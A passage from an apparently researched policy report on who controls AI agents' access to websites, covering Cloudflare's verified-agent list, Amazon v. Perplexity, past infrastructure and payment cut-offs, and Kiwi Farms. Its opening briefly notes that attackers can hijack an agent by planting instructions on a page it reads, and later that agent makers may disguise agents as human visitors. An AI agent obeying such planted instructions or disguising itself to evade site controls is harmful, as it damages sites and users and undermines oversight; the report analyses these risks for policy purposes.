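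The objection is weaker when a harmful agent has an honest operator. An attacker can hijack a registered agent by planting instructions on a page it reads, and a careless operator can release an agent that overloads websites. These agents will usually keep signing their requests while they do damage, so an intermediary can find and stop them.

A cut-off may also deter casual abusers. In the first round of seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never came back, and Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out the less committed operators. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals "alone would be a win". That standard suits DDoS attacks, many of which come from people with little skill, but is less suitable for agents if a few determined criminals could do most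 of the harm.

### Refusing every unidentified agent

Websites could respond by refusing every agent that does not identify itself. If they could recognise hidden agents, a criminal would have to register or imitate a person well enough to escape detection. Some large companies already refuse all outside agents.

The harm to legitimate visitors depends on how many lawful agents are unidentified and how often a website mistakes people for agents. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 9,000 from people and 1,000 from personal agents. Only 30 of the agents identify themselves, and 10 of the other 970 are abusive. The shop's detector catches 90 percent of unidentified agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people.

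| Per day | 30 agents identify themselves | 900 agents identify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive agents blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Lawful agents blocked | 864 | 81 |
| People blocked by mistake | 90 | 90 |

When few agents identify themselves, the shop turns away 954 lawful visitors to stop 9 abusive agents. That might be worthwhile for a bank, where one stolen account could cost thousands, but probably not for a shop selling socks. If 900 agents identified themselves, the number of lawful agents blocked would fall by about nine-tenths, but the shop would still block 90 people by mistake. The example also overstates how well the detector works, because abusive agents probably try harder than lawful ones to look human.

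A shop could reduce these mistakes by letting flagged visitors prove who they are, but many would leave instead. The medicine sellers in *Priceless* had this problem when they tried to keep investigators out. One began demanding photo identification from new customers in January 2012, and an advertiser complained on a forum that only about 10 percent of his orders were being completed. He stood to lose commission, so he may have exaggerated. Ordinary shoppers would also probably be less reluctant, because people buying medicines illegally have unusual reasons to avoid showing identification.

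Requiring a signature would not be enough either, since a criminal can sign requests with a new key. To keep criminals' agents out, websites would have to admit only agents that someone they trust has approved. This would give criminals fewer ways in, but lawful operators would also need approval to reach those sites.

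## How does the same control give power over commerce and speech?

When websites admit only the agents that a trusted party has approved, that party gains influence over where people can shop and what they can read through an agent. Most of this influence comes from default settings. A shop owner who turns on a rule admitting bots verified by Cloudflare decides once, perhaps years before a particular agent exists. After that, the shop follows Cloudflare's list, and nobody there reviews each agent.

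A single shop has little reason to investigate, because if it wrongly turns away a new agent, it may lose a few sales and never find out. The agent's operator loses access to every shop that uses the rule, and can't realistically persuade thousands of owners to write an exception.

If 1,000 shops each judge a new agent independently, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing it, the agent loses about 50 shops. If 900 of those shops instead follow one list whose owner has the same error rate, the average is still 50 wrongful refusals per agent, but 19 agents in 20 lose about 5 shops and the other loses about 905. A specialist would probably make fewer mistakes than a shopkeeper. With an error rate of 1 percent, the list would bring the average down to 14, but an operator whose agent was wrongly refused by the list's owner would still have few shops left to use.

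### What chokepoint theory adds

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a similar power between states in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. American officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

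Both effects carry over to agents. Removing an agent from a widely used list shuts it out of the sites that rely on the list, and a company that checks signatures for many sites can see which agents visit them and how often. However, Farrell and Newman were writing about governments. Cloudflare is an American company, so American officials could try to use its list as they used SWIFT, but the dispute over the list has so far been about the company's own judgement. It is also easier for a website to depart from the list than for a bank to leave SWIFT, because the website can write its own rule for one agent and keep all its other visitors, while a bank without SWIFT struggles to reach other banks.

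In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) and *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin examines how governments control speech through private companies. Instead of punishing a speaker, a government can press the companies that carry the speech to block it. Those companies tend to block too much, because they risk a penalty for carrying unlawful speech and lose little by blocking lawful speech. Balkin calls this collateral censorship. An intermediary liable for the agents it approves would have the same incentive, since it would lose almost nothing by rejecting an unfamiliar research agent. The comparison is weaker when an agent is only booking a haircut, or when its user can open the same page in an ordinary browser.

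Natasha Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) is about companies that enforce rules without a court order. Payment firms, search engines, marketplaces and domain registrars made non-binding agreements with brand owners to stop serving sellers of counterfeits, and government officials encouraged them to do so. Cloudflare's policy is similar private regulation, because an operator can lose verified status for bad etiquette that breaks no law. But the companies Tusikov describes acted after a complaint, whereas on sites that admit only verified agents, a new agent needs approval before it has done anything, so verification works more like a licence.

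### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the leading court case on shopping agents, Amazon itself refused the agent, without an intermediary. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart.

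In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended her order before it took effect and overturned it on August 4.

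The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on which computers communicate with each other, as described in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The browser on the user's own machine requests a page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, and that the CFAA covers access by a person. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

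Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser's autofill, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Autofill doesn't choose which product to buy, so the comparison understates what the assistant does. But the court's test was who gained entry to Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to settle how much an agent decides for itself.

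The judges limited their ruling to "access" under the anti-hacking laws and left open claims such as interference with Amazon's business. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

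Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In the latest ruling, reported on December 1, a federal judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on the evidence then before the court about how Comet worked, so it may not protect every version of the assistant.

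The August ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. Seven weeks later, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse without going to court. Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had accepted.

### What a refusal costs the buyer, the seller and the agent maker

A buyer loses a quick way to compare Amazon with other shops. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this point in support of Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by four other organisations including Mozilla. The brief cites a ProPublica investigation that used software posing as an ordinary customer and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. The appeals court also wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

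Amazon presents the refusal as protection for the buyer. It objects that Muse seems to store login details, while Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. If Amazon is right, a careful shop would have good reason to refuse. Amazon also says that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and so recommend products without regard to the customer's history. This objection is less persuasive, because a customer who sends an agent may be trying to avoid Amazon's recommendations.

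The buyer may also face a legal risk. If the buyer is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon could pursue the buyer instead of Perplexity. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He warns that people could accidentally incur serious liability if they had to check their permission to visit every website.

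Sellers can lose sales without refusing anyone. An independent merchant on Amazon has no say in whether Amazon admits an agent, and when Amazon refuses one, the agent's users can't buy the merchant's goods there through it. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare tells businesses that they are "effectively offline" for customers whose agents can't see them. Cloudflare sells services that make sites visible to agents, and "offline" is an exaggeration for now because most shoppers still visit shops themselves. Shops can also lose sales by mistaking genuine shoppers for abusers. Grigorik, a representative of Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, told Search Engine Journal that each such false positive can turn a purchase into an abandoned cart.

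Amazon's interests differ from those of the merchants on its site because it also sells advertising. Perplexity says Amazon is blocking Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which competes with agents like Comet. It could have both safety and commercial reasons for blocking an agent, and an outsider can't easily tell which one decided the matter. The same problem arises when an intermediary sells agent tools and also judges other companies' agents.

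If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it with one rule. An agent maker that expects to be refused has a reason to disguise its agent as a human visitor, which also makes abusive agents harder to spot. The ruling favours agents that run on the user's own device. Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Several of the first agents on Cloudflare's signed list made such connections because they ran in remote browsers. The agents that had gone furthest to identify themselves may therefore get the least protection from the ruling.

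Amazon's store is large, but Comet can still shop elsewhere when Amazon refuses it. An intermediary's refusal could block an agent at many shops, and the buyer would have no contract with the intermediary. Cloudflare, one such intermediary, removed Perplexity's crawlers from its verified list in 2025.

### Reading, searching and posting through an agent

People might also ask agents to follow a local council's decisions, search for flats or reply on a forum. Blocking those agents limits what their users can practically find out or say, even if the users can still visit every page themselves.

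The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute also backed Perplexity in court. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argue that journalists and researchers can often investigate large platforms only with automated tools. They quote the Ninth Circuit's warning that giving platforms full control over their data could create "information monopolies". EFF's brief describes a study of Airbnb in which researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to hosts. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. A company under investigation would have a motive to refuse such a tool.

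EFF says Amazon sought a "veto power" over how the public uses information on Amazon's pages. The group warns that if a site could treat any tool it disliked as a hacking tool, it could forbid screen readers and password managers. Losing an agent may harm a blind user far more than someone who finds shopping tedious. The worry is plausible, since Facebook sent a legal threat in 2020 to the developers of a browser that only changed how Facebook's site looked.

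Site owners also have reasons to restrict agents. They pay for the servers, and many recover the cost from adverts that agents don't see. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Goldman accepts that operators need to be able to block hostile visitors, though he expects them to claim more power than they need. A forum that accepts only posts written by people is also choosing what to publish, and its members can still write for themselves.

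Forcing websites to admit every agent could reduce access to information. In a post quoted by PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot*, Cloudflare says a website can't tell whether an agent is fetching a page for one person's report or to train a model for a million users. It expects sites that can't manage this traffic to require an account before showing anything, or to leave the web and sell their content directly to AI companies. Cloudflare sells protection from such traffic, but its prediction is plausible for publishers that depend on adverts.

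The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The US First Amendment restricts governments, so it gives a person whose agent Amazon blocks no claim against Amazon. The ACLU and EFF briefs were about whether the state should punish people for building or using such tools. A site could keep its right to block an agent without the right to treat the agent's maker as a criminal.

A site owner's right to refuse agents supports the owner's decision about their own site, but it is a much weaker justification for a central list. An owner who left a default switched on may not have made any decision about agents. A central list is also worse for readers, because someone whose agent can't open one newspaper can try another, but a mistake on a shared list may block it from both.

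### The dispute over signed agents

Cloudflare's announcement of signed agents in August 2025 extended these worries to the company's own list. One supporter, the remote browser company Browserbase, compared Web Bot Auth to a passport and said it could now vouch for the "good intentions" of its customers' agents. That was too generous, because a signature doesn't show intentions. But Browserbase had a real problem, since defences against abusive bots were also stopping agents doing useful work.

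A developer writing as Positive Blue, apparently Jordi Montes, called signed agents "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He agreed that websites needed a way to identify agents, but objected to one company, Cloudflare, running an allowlist for the open web and telling builders to apply. He wanted open proof of who had authorised each request, which any website could check without asking Cloudflare. The journalist Mathew Ingram quotes the post at length in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* and notes that Montes runs a payment service for agents, so he would gain from easier access.

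In an Agent Community post, Balázs Nemethi praised the signature standard but criticised what Cloudflare had built around it. At the time, an agent needed a minimum volume of traffic to qualify, and Cloudflare removed inactive agents until their traffic picked up again. A new agent could get stuck if it needed approval to attract users and users to get approval. Nemethi thought the rules made commercial sense because strict vetting keeps the badge valuable to Cloudflare's customers. He wanted a neutral directory, with each website setting its own policy.

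Ingram, who uses Cloudflare for his own website, was less hostile. He thought the company's motives were mostly good and that its tools might become an open standard. But he worried that a company already controlling an important part of the internet would gain more power, and he cited its decision to drop the forum Kiwi Farms as a reason for caution.

Cloudflare answers that websites make the final decision and that anyone can use the standard. In its announcement, it said it would make it easier for agents and websites to interact "(or not!)". When it later proposed the open registry format, it said that anyone could write a list and that it hoped for an "open ecosystem of curators".

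The open format addresses Montes's objection to a single allowlist better than it addresses the problem of defaults. A website can ignore Cloudflare's list, and a rival can publish its own, but a site owner who has never thought about agents is unlikely to look for another list. The open format will spread power only if other lists become as easy to adopt as the one already built into the site's security service.

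In the post quoted by PC Gamer, which was about anonymous credentials, Cloudflare also proposed a test for when verification has gone too far. It warned that once websites can check such proofs, "what gets proven can expand". The test is whether anyone, anywhere, could still build their own device or browser, run any operating system and get onto the web. If only devices from certain manufacturers would be accepted, Cloudflare wrote, "we should stop".

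The test gives a mixed result for agents. Anyone can build an agent, generate a key and sign requests without Cloudflare's permission. But to enter a site that admits only verified agents, the builder must also satisfy Cloudflare's policy. If a site requires verification only for password changes, a new agent can still use most of the web. Cloudflare would fail its own test if most sites required verification just to read a page.

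## What happened when Cloudflare and domain registrars dropped websites?

Between 2017 and 2022, Cloudflare dropped three websites over what people posted on them, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, worried publicly about each decision. Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, dropped two of the same sites. No court had ordered these removals, so they give some idea of how an infrastructure company decides whom to cut off when the choice is its own.

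### A neo-Nazi site and a message board

In August 2017 the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, published an article attacking Heather Heyer, who had died protesting a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The registrar GoDaddy dropped the site after a public outcry, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*. GoDaddy gave the owners 24 hours to find another provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*, and Google also refused the site. Cloudflare stopped protecting the site from DDoS attacks on August 16.

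Cloudflare had put up with the Daily Stormer's content for years. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017) that the tipping point came when the site's team claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. The only rule he cited was a line in the terms of service that lets Cloudflare drop users "at our sole discretion".

In a blunter email to staff, he said he "woke up this morning in a bad mood", called the legal team, and had another team stop the service, according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*. He added, "No one should have that power."

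In his public post, Prince argued that due process mattered more here than free speech. He said people should be able to know the rules a system will follow, and decisions should be public and not arbitrary. His decision did not meet that standard, and Fortune (2017) reports that he called it "arbitrary". He also expected the decision to weaken Cloudflare's position with governments. Since 2013 the company had stated in its transparency reports that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, and it now had to debate whether to delete that statement.

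Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board with very little moderation. The man suspected of a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement on the site just before the attack. Prince noted similar posts before attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Poway, California. Cloudflare notified 8chan and ended the service at midnight the same day.

In *Terminating Service for 8Chan* (2019), Prince gave something closer to a rule this time, writing that Cloudflare would drop platforms that had "demonstrated they directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". He accepted that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He had earlier worried that his power was arbitrary because it depended on one man's mood, but now he worried that the company lacked "political legitimacy". He thought a company in Cloudflare's position could hardly be transparent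 and consistent about content, because most people who visit a site never see the network in front of it.

Prince didn't expect dropping 8chan to achieve much. The Daily Stormer had quickly come back through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and the site boasted of having more readers than ever. Prince wrote that Cloudflare had "solved our own problem" but not the internet's.

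### Hosting a site and protecting it

Cloudflare usually justifies keeping customers it finds repugnant by saying that it doesn't host them. A host stores a site's pages on its own machines, so removing them takes them offline. Cloudflare's security service stands between visitors and a server that somebody else runs. If Cloudflare drops the site, the pages stay on that server, but attackers can get at it.

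Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, turned this distinction into a policy on August 31, 2022.

| Service | What Cloudflare does | When it cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Stores the content | When it believes content is illegal or harmful, as narrowly as possible |
| Security | Filters attacks on a server run by someone else | For sanctioned customers, content illegal in the United States, or a legal order, which it applies only in the country concerned |
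| Core services, such as looking up domain names | Helps browsers find any site | Rarely; it usually fights such orders, because a block would apply worldwide |

Prince and Starzak compared dropping security customers to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of bad people. They also reported that after both earlier terminations, Cloudflare saw a "dramatic increase" in authoritarian governments asking it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification. They concluded that dropping security customers was "not a power Cloudflare should hold", and that the company had not necessarily been right to use it twice.

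For a site with enough enemies, losing Cloudflare's protection can have the same result as losing its host. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in 2017 that attacks had become so large that anyone a site upset could knock it offline unless it had a network like Cloudflare's. The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way so that they could take the site down.

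Critics also object that the distinction lets Cloudflare avoid responsibility for abuse it could stop. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of abusive internet addresses and domains, calls the distinction the "troublesome point" of the company's policy and describes a phishing campaign that ran for months on domains using Cloudflare's servers. This objection is stronger for phishing than for offensive speech, because a phishing page has no lawful use. As of July 2026, Cloudflare still bases its response on the type of service, according to *Our approach to abuse*.

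### Three days later

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members collect private information about people and harass them. In August 2022 someone falsely told police in London, Ontario, that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist and streamer, had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. On August 22 she started an online campaign to get Cloudflare to drop the forum. Cloudflare's August 31 policy didn't name Kiwi Farms, but everyone involved could read it as a refusal to do so.

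On September 3, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), the company wrote that threats on the site had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". It had been reporting posts to police in several countries for two weeks, but the danger was growing faster than the police were responding. Fortune (2022) reported that Prince called the decision "dangerous" and said Cloudflare was not comfortable with it.

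Cloudflare denied acting directly because of the campaign, but said the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive and that their aggression was the reason for the block. The company asked people not to treat the decision as a precedent, and wrote that it should have waited for legal process before dropping the Daily Stormer and 8chan. It wanted a way for infrastructure companies to work quickly with the authorities when lives were at risk, but none existed.

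Cloudflare stressed that it had never hosted Kiwi Farms, but it was the forum's registrar and also looked up its domain name for browsers. Domain Incite thought Cloudflare was probably using those lookups to block the site. If so, Cloudflare acted through a core service, where its three-day-old policy had set the highest bar for intervening.

### Registrars and their contracts

Cloudflare had become the forum's registrar because DreamHost no longer wanted to be. In July 2021, after the suicide of a software developer whom forum members had harassed, DreamHost gave the forum's owner, Joshua Moon, 14 days to move his domain. DreamHost would not confirm this to Vice, describing itself as a "content-neutral provider" that didn't control what customers published. Moon said he had found a Russian registrar and was looking for an American one as a backup. Within days the domain seemed to be moving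 to Cloudflare, according to Gizmodo Australia.

The 14 days gave Moon time to move, and the forum stayed online. Notice protects customers who have been treated unfairly, but it also gives harmful ones time to prepare. The Daily Stormer fared worse with the 24 hours GoDaddy gave it, and within days it had retreated to the dark web, a part of the internet that needs special software.

Registrars had little else to guide them in such cases. Most follow contracts with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, and since April 5, 2024, these contracts have required them to act against "DNS abuse". ICANN's *Advisory* defines this as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of the other four. A registrar with "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for any of these must promptly do what is reasonably necessary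 to stop or disrupt the abuse.

The duty includes a limit on overblocking. In ICANN's first example, a five-day-old domain contains only a fake bank login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the second, the phishing page is on one branch of a car dealership's three-year-old site. Suspending the domain would take down every franchise's pages and the company's email, so the registrar asks the company to remove the phishing page by a set date.

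Harassment and hate speech are not among the abuses that ICANN's 2024 amendments require registrars to act on. Registrars, registries and ICANN agreed beforehand that the amendments would not cover website content, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*. If a registrar faced the Daily Stormer or Kiwi Farms today, it could still drop them under its own terms, but the amendments wouldn't require it to.

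In its first two months, ICANN's enforcement of this narrow list led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains and disable 328 phishing sites (ICANN, 2024). These figures don't show whether phishing fell, and phishers can replace a lost domain as easily as spammers can. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* argues that ICANN needs to go further, partly because European rules have overtaken its contracts.

### What the withdrawals did to Kiwi Farms

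*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) is the most detailed measurement of what happens when companies drop a site. It compares activity before and after September 3, 2022, using the forum's entire public record from January 2013 to the end of 2022 (10.1 million posts by 59,160 users). It also draws on messages from the forum's Telegram channels, tweets from the campaign against the forum, posts on a rival forum and estimates of web traffic.

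| Date in 2022 | What happened | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| August 23 | A DDoS attack, the day after the campaign began | Posts fell by about 35 percent and recovered the next day |
| September 3 | Cloudflare withdrew | Activity fell by about 20 percent; a Russian address still worked |
| September 5–6 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, withdrew, followed by the bot-screening service hCaptcha | The Russian address went down and activity fell much further |
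| September 15 | DiamWall, a third protection firm, withdrew, as did the provider of another address | By September 18 every address had failed, and posting stopped for about a week |
| October 23 | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level networks that carry the internet's traffic, blocked the forum | Another silent week |
| October 30 | The forum found other routes | Mostly stable until the end of the year |

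Cloudflare's decision alone had fairly little effect. At first it even drew attention to the forum, as visits to its addresses rose by about 50 percent and searches for its name rose sevenfold. The forum went silent only after a series of other companies had also dropped it.

Each time an address failed, users moved to another one or to Telegram. In early October and again in November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. When the forum recovered, users returned and the channels gradually became less active. Posting on the rival forum did not change significantly, so there is no sign that many users moved there, although its users post anonymously and nobody can track them individually.

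By the end of 2022, posts, threads, active users and traffic were all at about half their earlier level. The loss was uneven.

| Group | Had posted before September 3 | Posted again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Core users, the most active 9 percent, who wrote about 80 percent of posts | 5,159 | 2,529 (49 percent) |
| Casual users | 52,430 | 6,915 (13 percent) |
| Newcomers | – | 1,488 |

The study estimates that roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but this probably overstates the effect of the campaign. The two groups who had posted before September 3 include everyone who had posted in almost a decade, and some of them must have lost interest years earlier. The halving of daily activity is a better measure. The core users who stayed still posted about three times a day, down from three and a half.

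The newcomers were at first more hostile than existing members. In their first two weeks, their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher than before on software that rates toxicity, but the scores later fell to the existing members' level.

The campaign was a response to harassment outside the forum, but Vu and colleagues had no data on that harassment or on private posts. Half as many posts may have meant fewer victims, or the people who left may have been mostly spectators. In 2023 the forum survived more attacks, spent May to July mainly on the dark web, and then returned at a new address with an unstable connection.

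Kiwi Farms lasted partly because Moon was more persistent than his opponents. He built his own defences against attacks and set up his own hosting company. The campaign's tweets peaked at nearly 900 on August 25 and fell below 100 a day within a few weeks. Sorrenti tweeted that the forum was dead and that she was moving on to the next campaign.

### When governments give the orders

Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could have done better. A regulator would have to get a court order against one company and see how the forum reacted before going back to court for the next, which they think would stretch each round from hours to months. They expect a cut-off to last only if the authorities can also arrest or deter the person who keeps restoring the site, which is difficult when that person publicly denounces its members' crimes.

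Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case in 2025 under the Online Safety Act against a forum about suicide. The forum had lost a domain in 2021, when the registrar Epik dropped it, and has since registered another through Cloudflare, according to Domain Incite. Epik is known for accepting customers whom others reject, so its decision shows that websites can't always rely on permissive registrars. A year later, Epik was providing services to Kiwi Farms, the Daily Dot reported.

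Government orders can also affect people who have nothing to do with the target. In November 2026, Quad9, which runs a service that looks up domain names, withdrew from France because the country required such services to block sites. French users lost the service, including those who had never tried to visit a banned site. Cloudflare's *Quad9's withdrawal from France* (2026) calls the withdrawal "a canary in the coal mine", though Cloudflare runs a competing service and opposes such orders.

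### From websites to agents

Over five years, Cloudflare gave three reasons for dropping websites, which were a false claim that it supported a site, lawlessness and an emergency. Its decision to drop Kiwi Farms contradicted a three-day-old policy. Other companies also departed from their stated positions. DDoS-Guard said it normally restricted a site only in cases such as a court order, but it dropped Kiwi Farms after "multiple" complaints, according to The Independent. DiamWall said public pressure was a bad reason to drop a customer, then made an exception for "revolting" content.

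An agent's operator would find such decisions hard to predict. Cloudflare's written grounds for removing a verified agent are more specific than "lawless by design", and most can be checked against an agent's traffic. But Cloudflare can still add a ground when a hard case comes along, as it recently did for organisations that repeatedly break its rules.

The fire department comparison doesn't fit agents well. Cloudflare protects almost any website that asks, but putting an agent on a verified list is more like giving it a reference, and few people think a company should have to vouch for everybody. The comparison would fit better if most websites turned away unverified agents.

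One part of the 2022 policy would suit agents better. Prince and Starzak wrote that Cloudflare will not automatically cut off a whole shopping-cart platform because one merchant breaks the hosting rules. They reasoned that the organisation closest to the content can judge it best and that broad takedowns harm innocent people. A remote browser service with thousands of customers is in the same position as the platform. But a block meant for one site can easily cut off others, as when Cloudflare's block on Kiwi Farms accidentally took down an unrelated neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company.

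Pressure to remove agents would come from more sources than the pressure to drop websites did in 2022. A retailer that sells through its own agent might complain about a rival's, and publishers might campaign against an agent that summarises their articles. A government might ask for the removal of an agent that journalists use to collect public records. Cloudflare's experience suggests that governments would cite earlier removals as precedents, even if the company had described them as exceptions. Some pressure is justified, as it was in 2022, when Sorrenti was in real danger and the police were slow. But justified and unjustified complaints reach a company in the same form, and the companies in 2022 had no settled way to tell them apart.

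Displacement would probably work differently for an agent than for a forum. Kiwi Farms kept its core members because they wanted that particular community and were willing to follow it from address to address. Most people who use a shopping agent only want their shopping done, so they would switch to another if shops started turning it away. A cut-off could therefore ruin a lawful operator within weeks, but a password thief has no such customers to lose.

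The companies were also most hesitant to drop a site when it had nowhere else to go. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues certificates proving a site's identity, gave Kiwi Farms three days' notice that it would revoke the certificates for its dark-web addresses. Its support staff then received threats, but Harica changed its mind because of one polite message explaining that only two organisations in the world issued such certificates. A day after announcing the revocation, it postponed it and left the matter to the police. An intermediary that knew it was most agents' only way into the web might hesitate for the same reason to cut off an agent, even one that deserved it.

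## What happened when payment companies cut off lawful businesses?

Online businesses have fewer alternatives to Visa and Mastercard than forums have to Cloudflare. Since 2010, payment companies have cut off a publisher of leaked documents and a classified-ads site, stopped card payments to a pornography site, and pushed two online shops to remove or hide games. Some of the material was illegal, but in each case the companies also hurt people who had broken no law.

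### How one rule reaches every merchant

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the request to its acquiring bank, which collects card payments on its behalf. Many small shops go through a processor such as Stripe, which deals with the acquiring bank for them. The acquiring bank passes the request to the card network, which passes it to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank then approves or refuses the payment.

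The shop usually has no contract with the network. The network's members are banks and other payment firms, and each acquiring bank promises that its merchants will follow the network's rules. If a merchant breaks one, the network can fine the bank, which typically passes the fine on to the merchant or closes its account. Changing banks doesn't help, because the new bank has made the same promise.

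Acquiring banks also warn each other about merchants they have dropped, through a Mastercard database called MATCH. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, says a bank must check MATCH before accepting a merchant and must add any merchant it drops for one of 13 reasons, including laundering and excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them). The bank has five days to add the name, according to Chargebacks911, which sells help with such disputes. The entry lasts five years and also covers the merchant's owners, so they can't easily start again under a new company name.

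A listing is a warning, not a ban, but Luqra, a payments firm, says most mainstream banks turn listed merchants away whatever the reason for the listing. Specialist processors may accept them at higher rates and hold back more of their revenue. To get off the list early, a merchant must normally ask the bank that put it there, and that bank need not remove an accurate entry. An entry can be accurate even when the merchant was a victim of the fraud behind it. MidMetrics, another vendor, says the housing charity Habitat for Humanity was once listed because criminals had used its merchant account.

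### WikiLeaks and the Icelandic courts

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it. Mastercard cited its rule against facilitating illegal activity, although no court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. The companies announced their decisions as they acted, so WikiLeaks had no time to object or find a replacement. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa*, WikiLeaks claimed that its revenue fell by 95 percent.

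DataCell, an Icelandic data-hosting company, tried to restore the donations in 2011. Its contract with Valitor, the networks' local partner, openly stated this purpose. Valitor turned against the deal within hours, according to The Reykjavík Grapevine. DataCell sued and won in a district court in 2012, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2013.

Iceland's Supreme Court found that Valitor had known what the payments were for and had no evidence that accepting them was illegal, The Green Sheet (2013) reported. The court called the refusal "baseless" and gave Valitor 15 days to resume payments or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day, according to American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. Valitor complied, and DataCell's lawyer said Visa Europe had written to tell him it would do the same.

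The case was about Valitor's contract, so the judges didn't need to decide whether the networks' own rules allowed them to block WikiLeaks. Because Valitor was connected to both networks, restoring its service alone was enough to let card donations through. But the ruling came more than two years after the cut-off, a long time for an organisation that depends on donations.

### A sheriff's letter about Backpage

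Backpage was an American site for classified adverts, including some for escorts. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed it promoted prostitution and sex trafficking. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard instead, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people buy adverts on Backpage with their cards.

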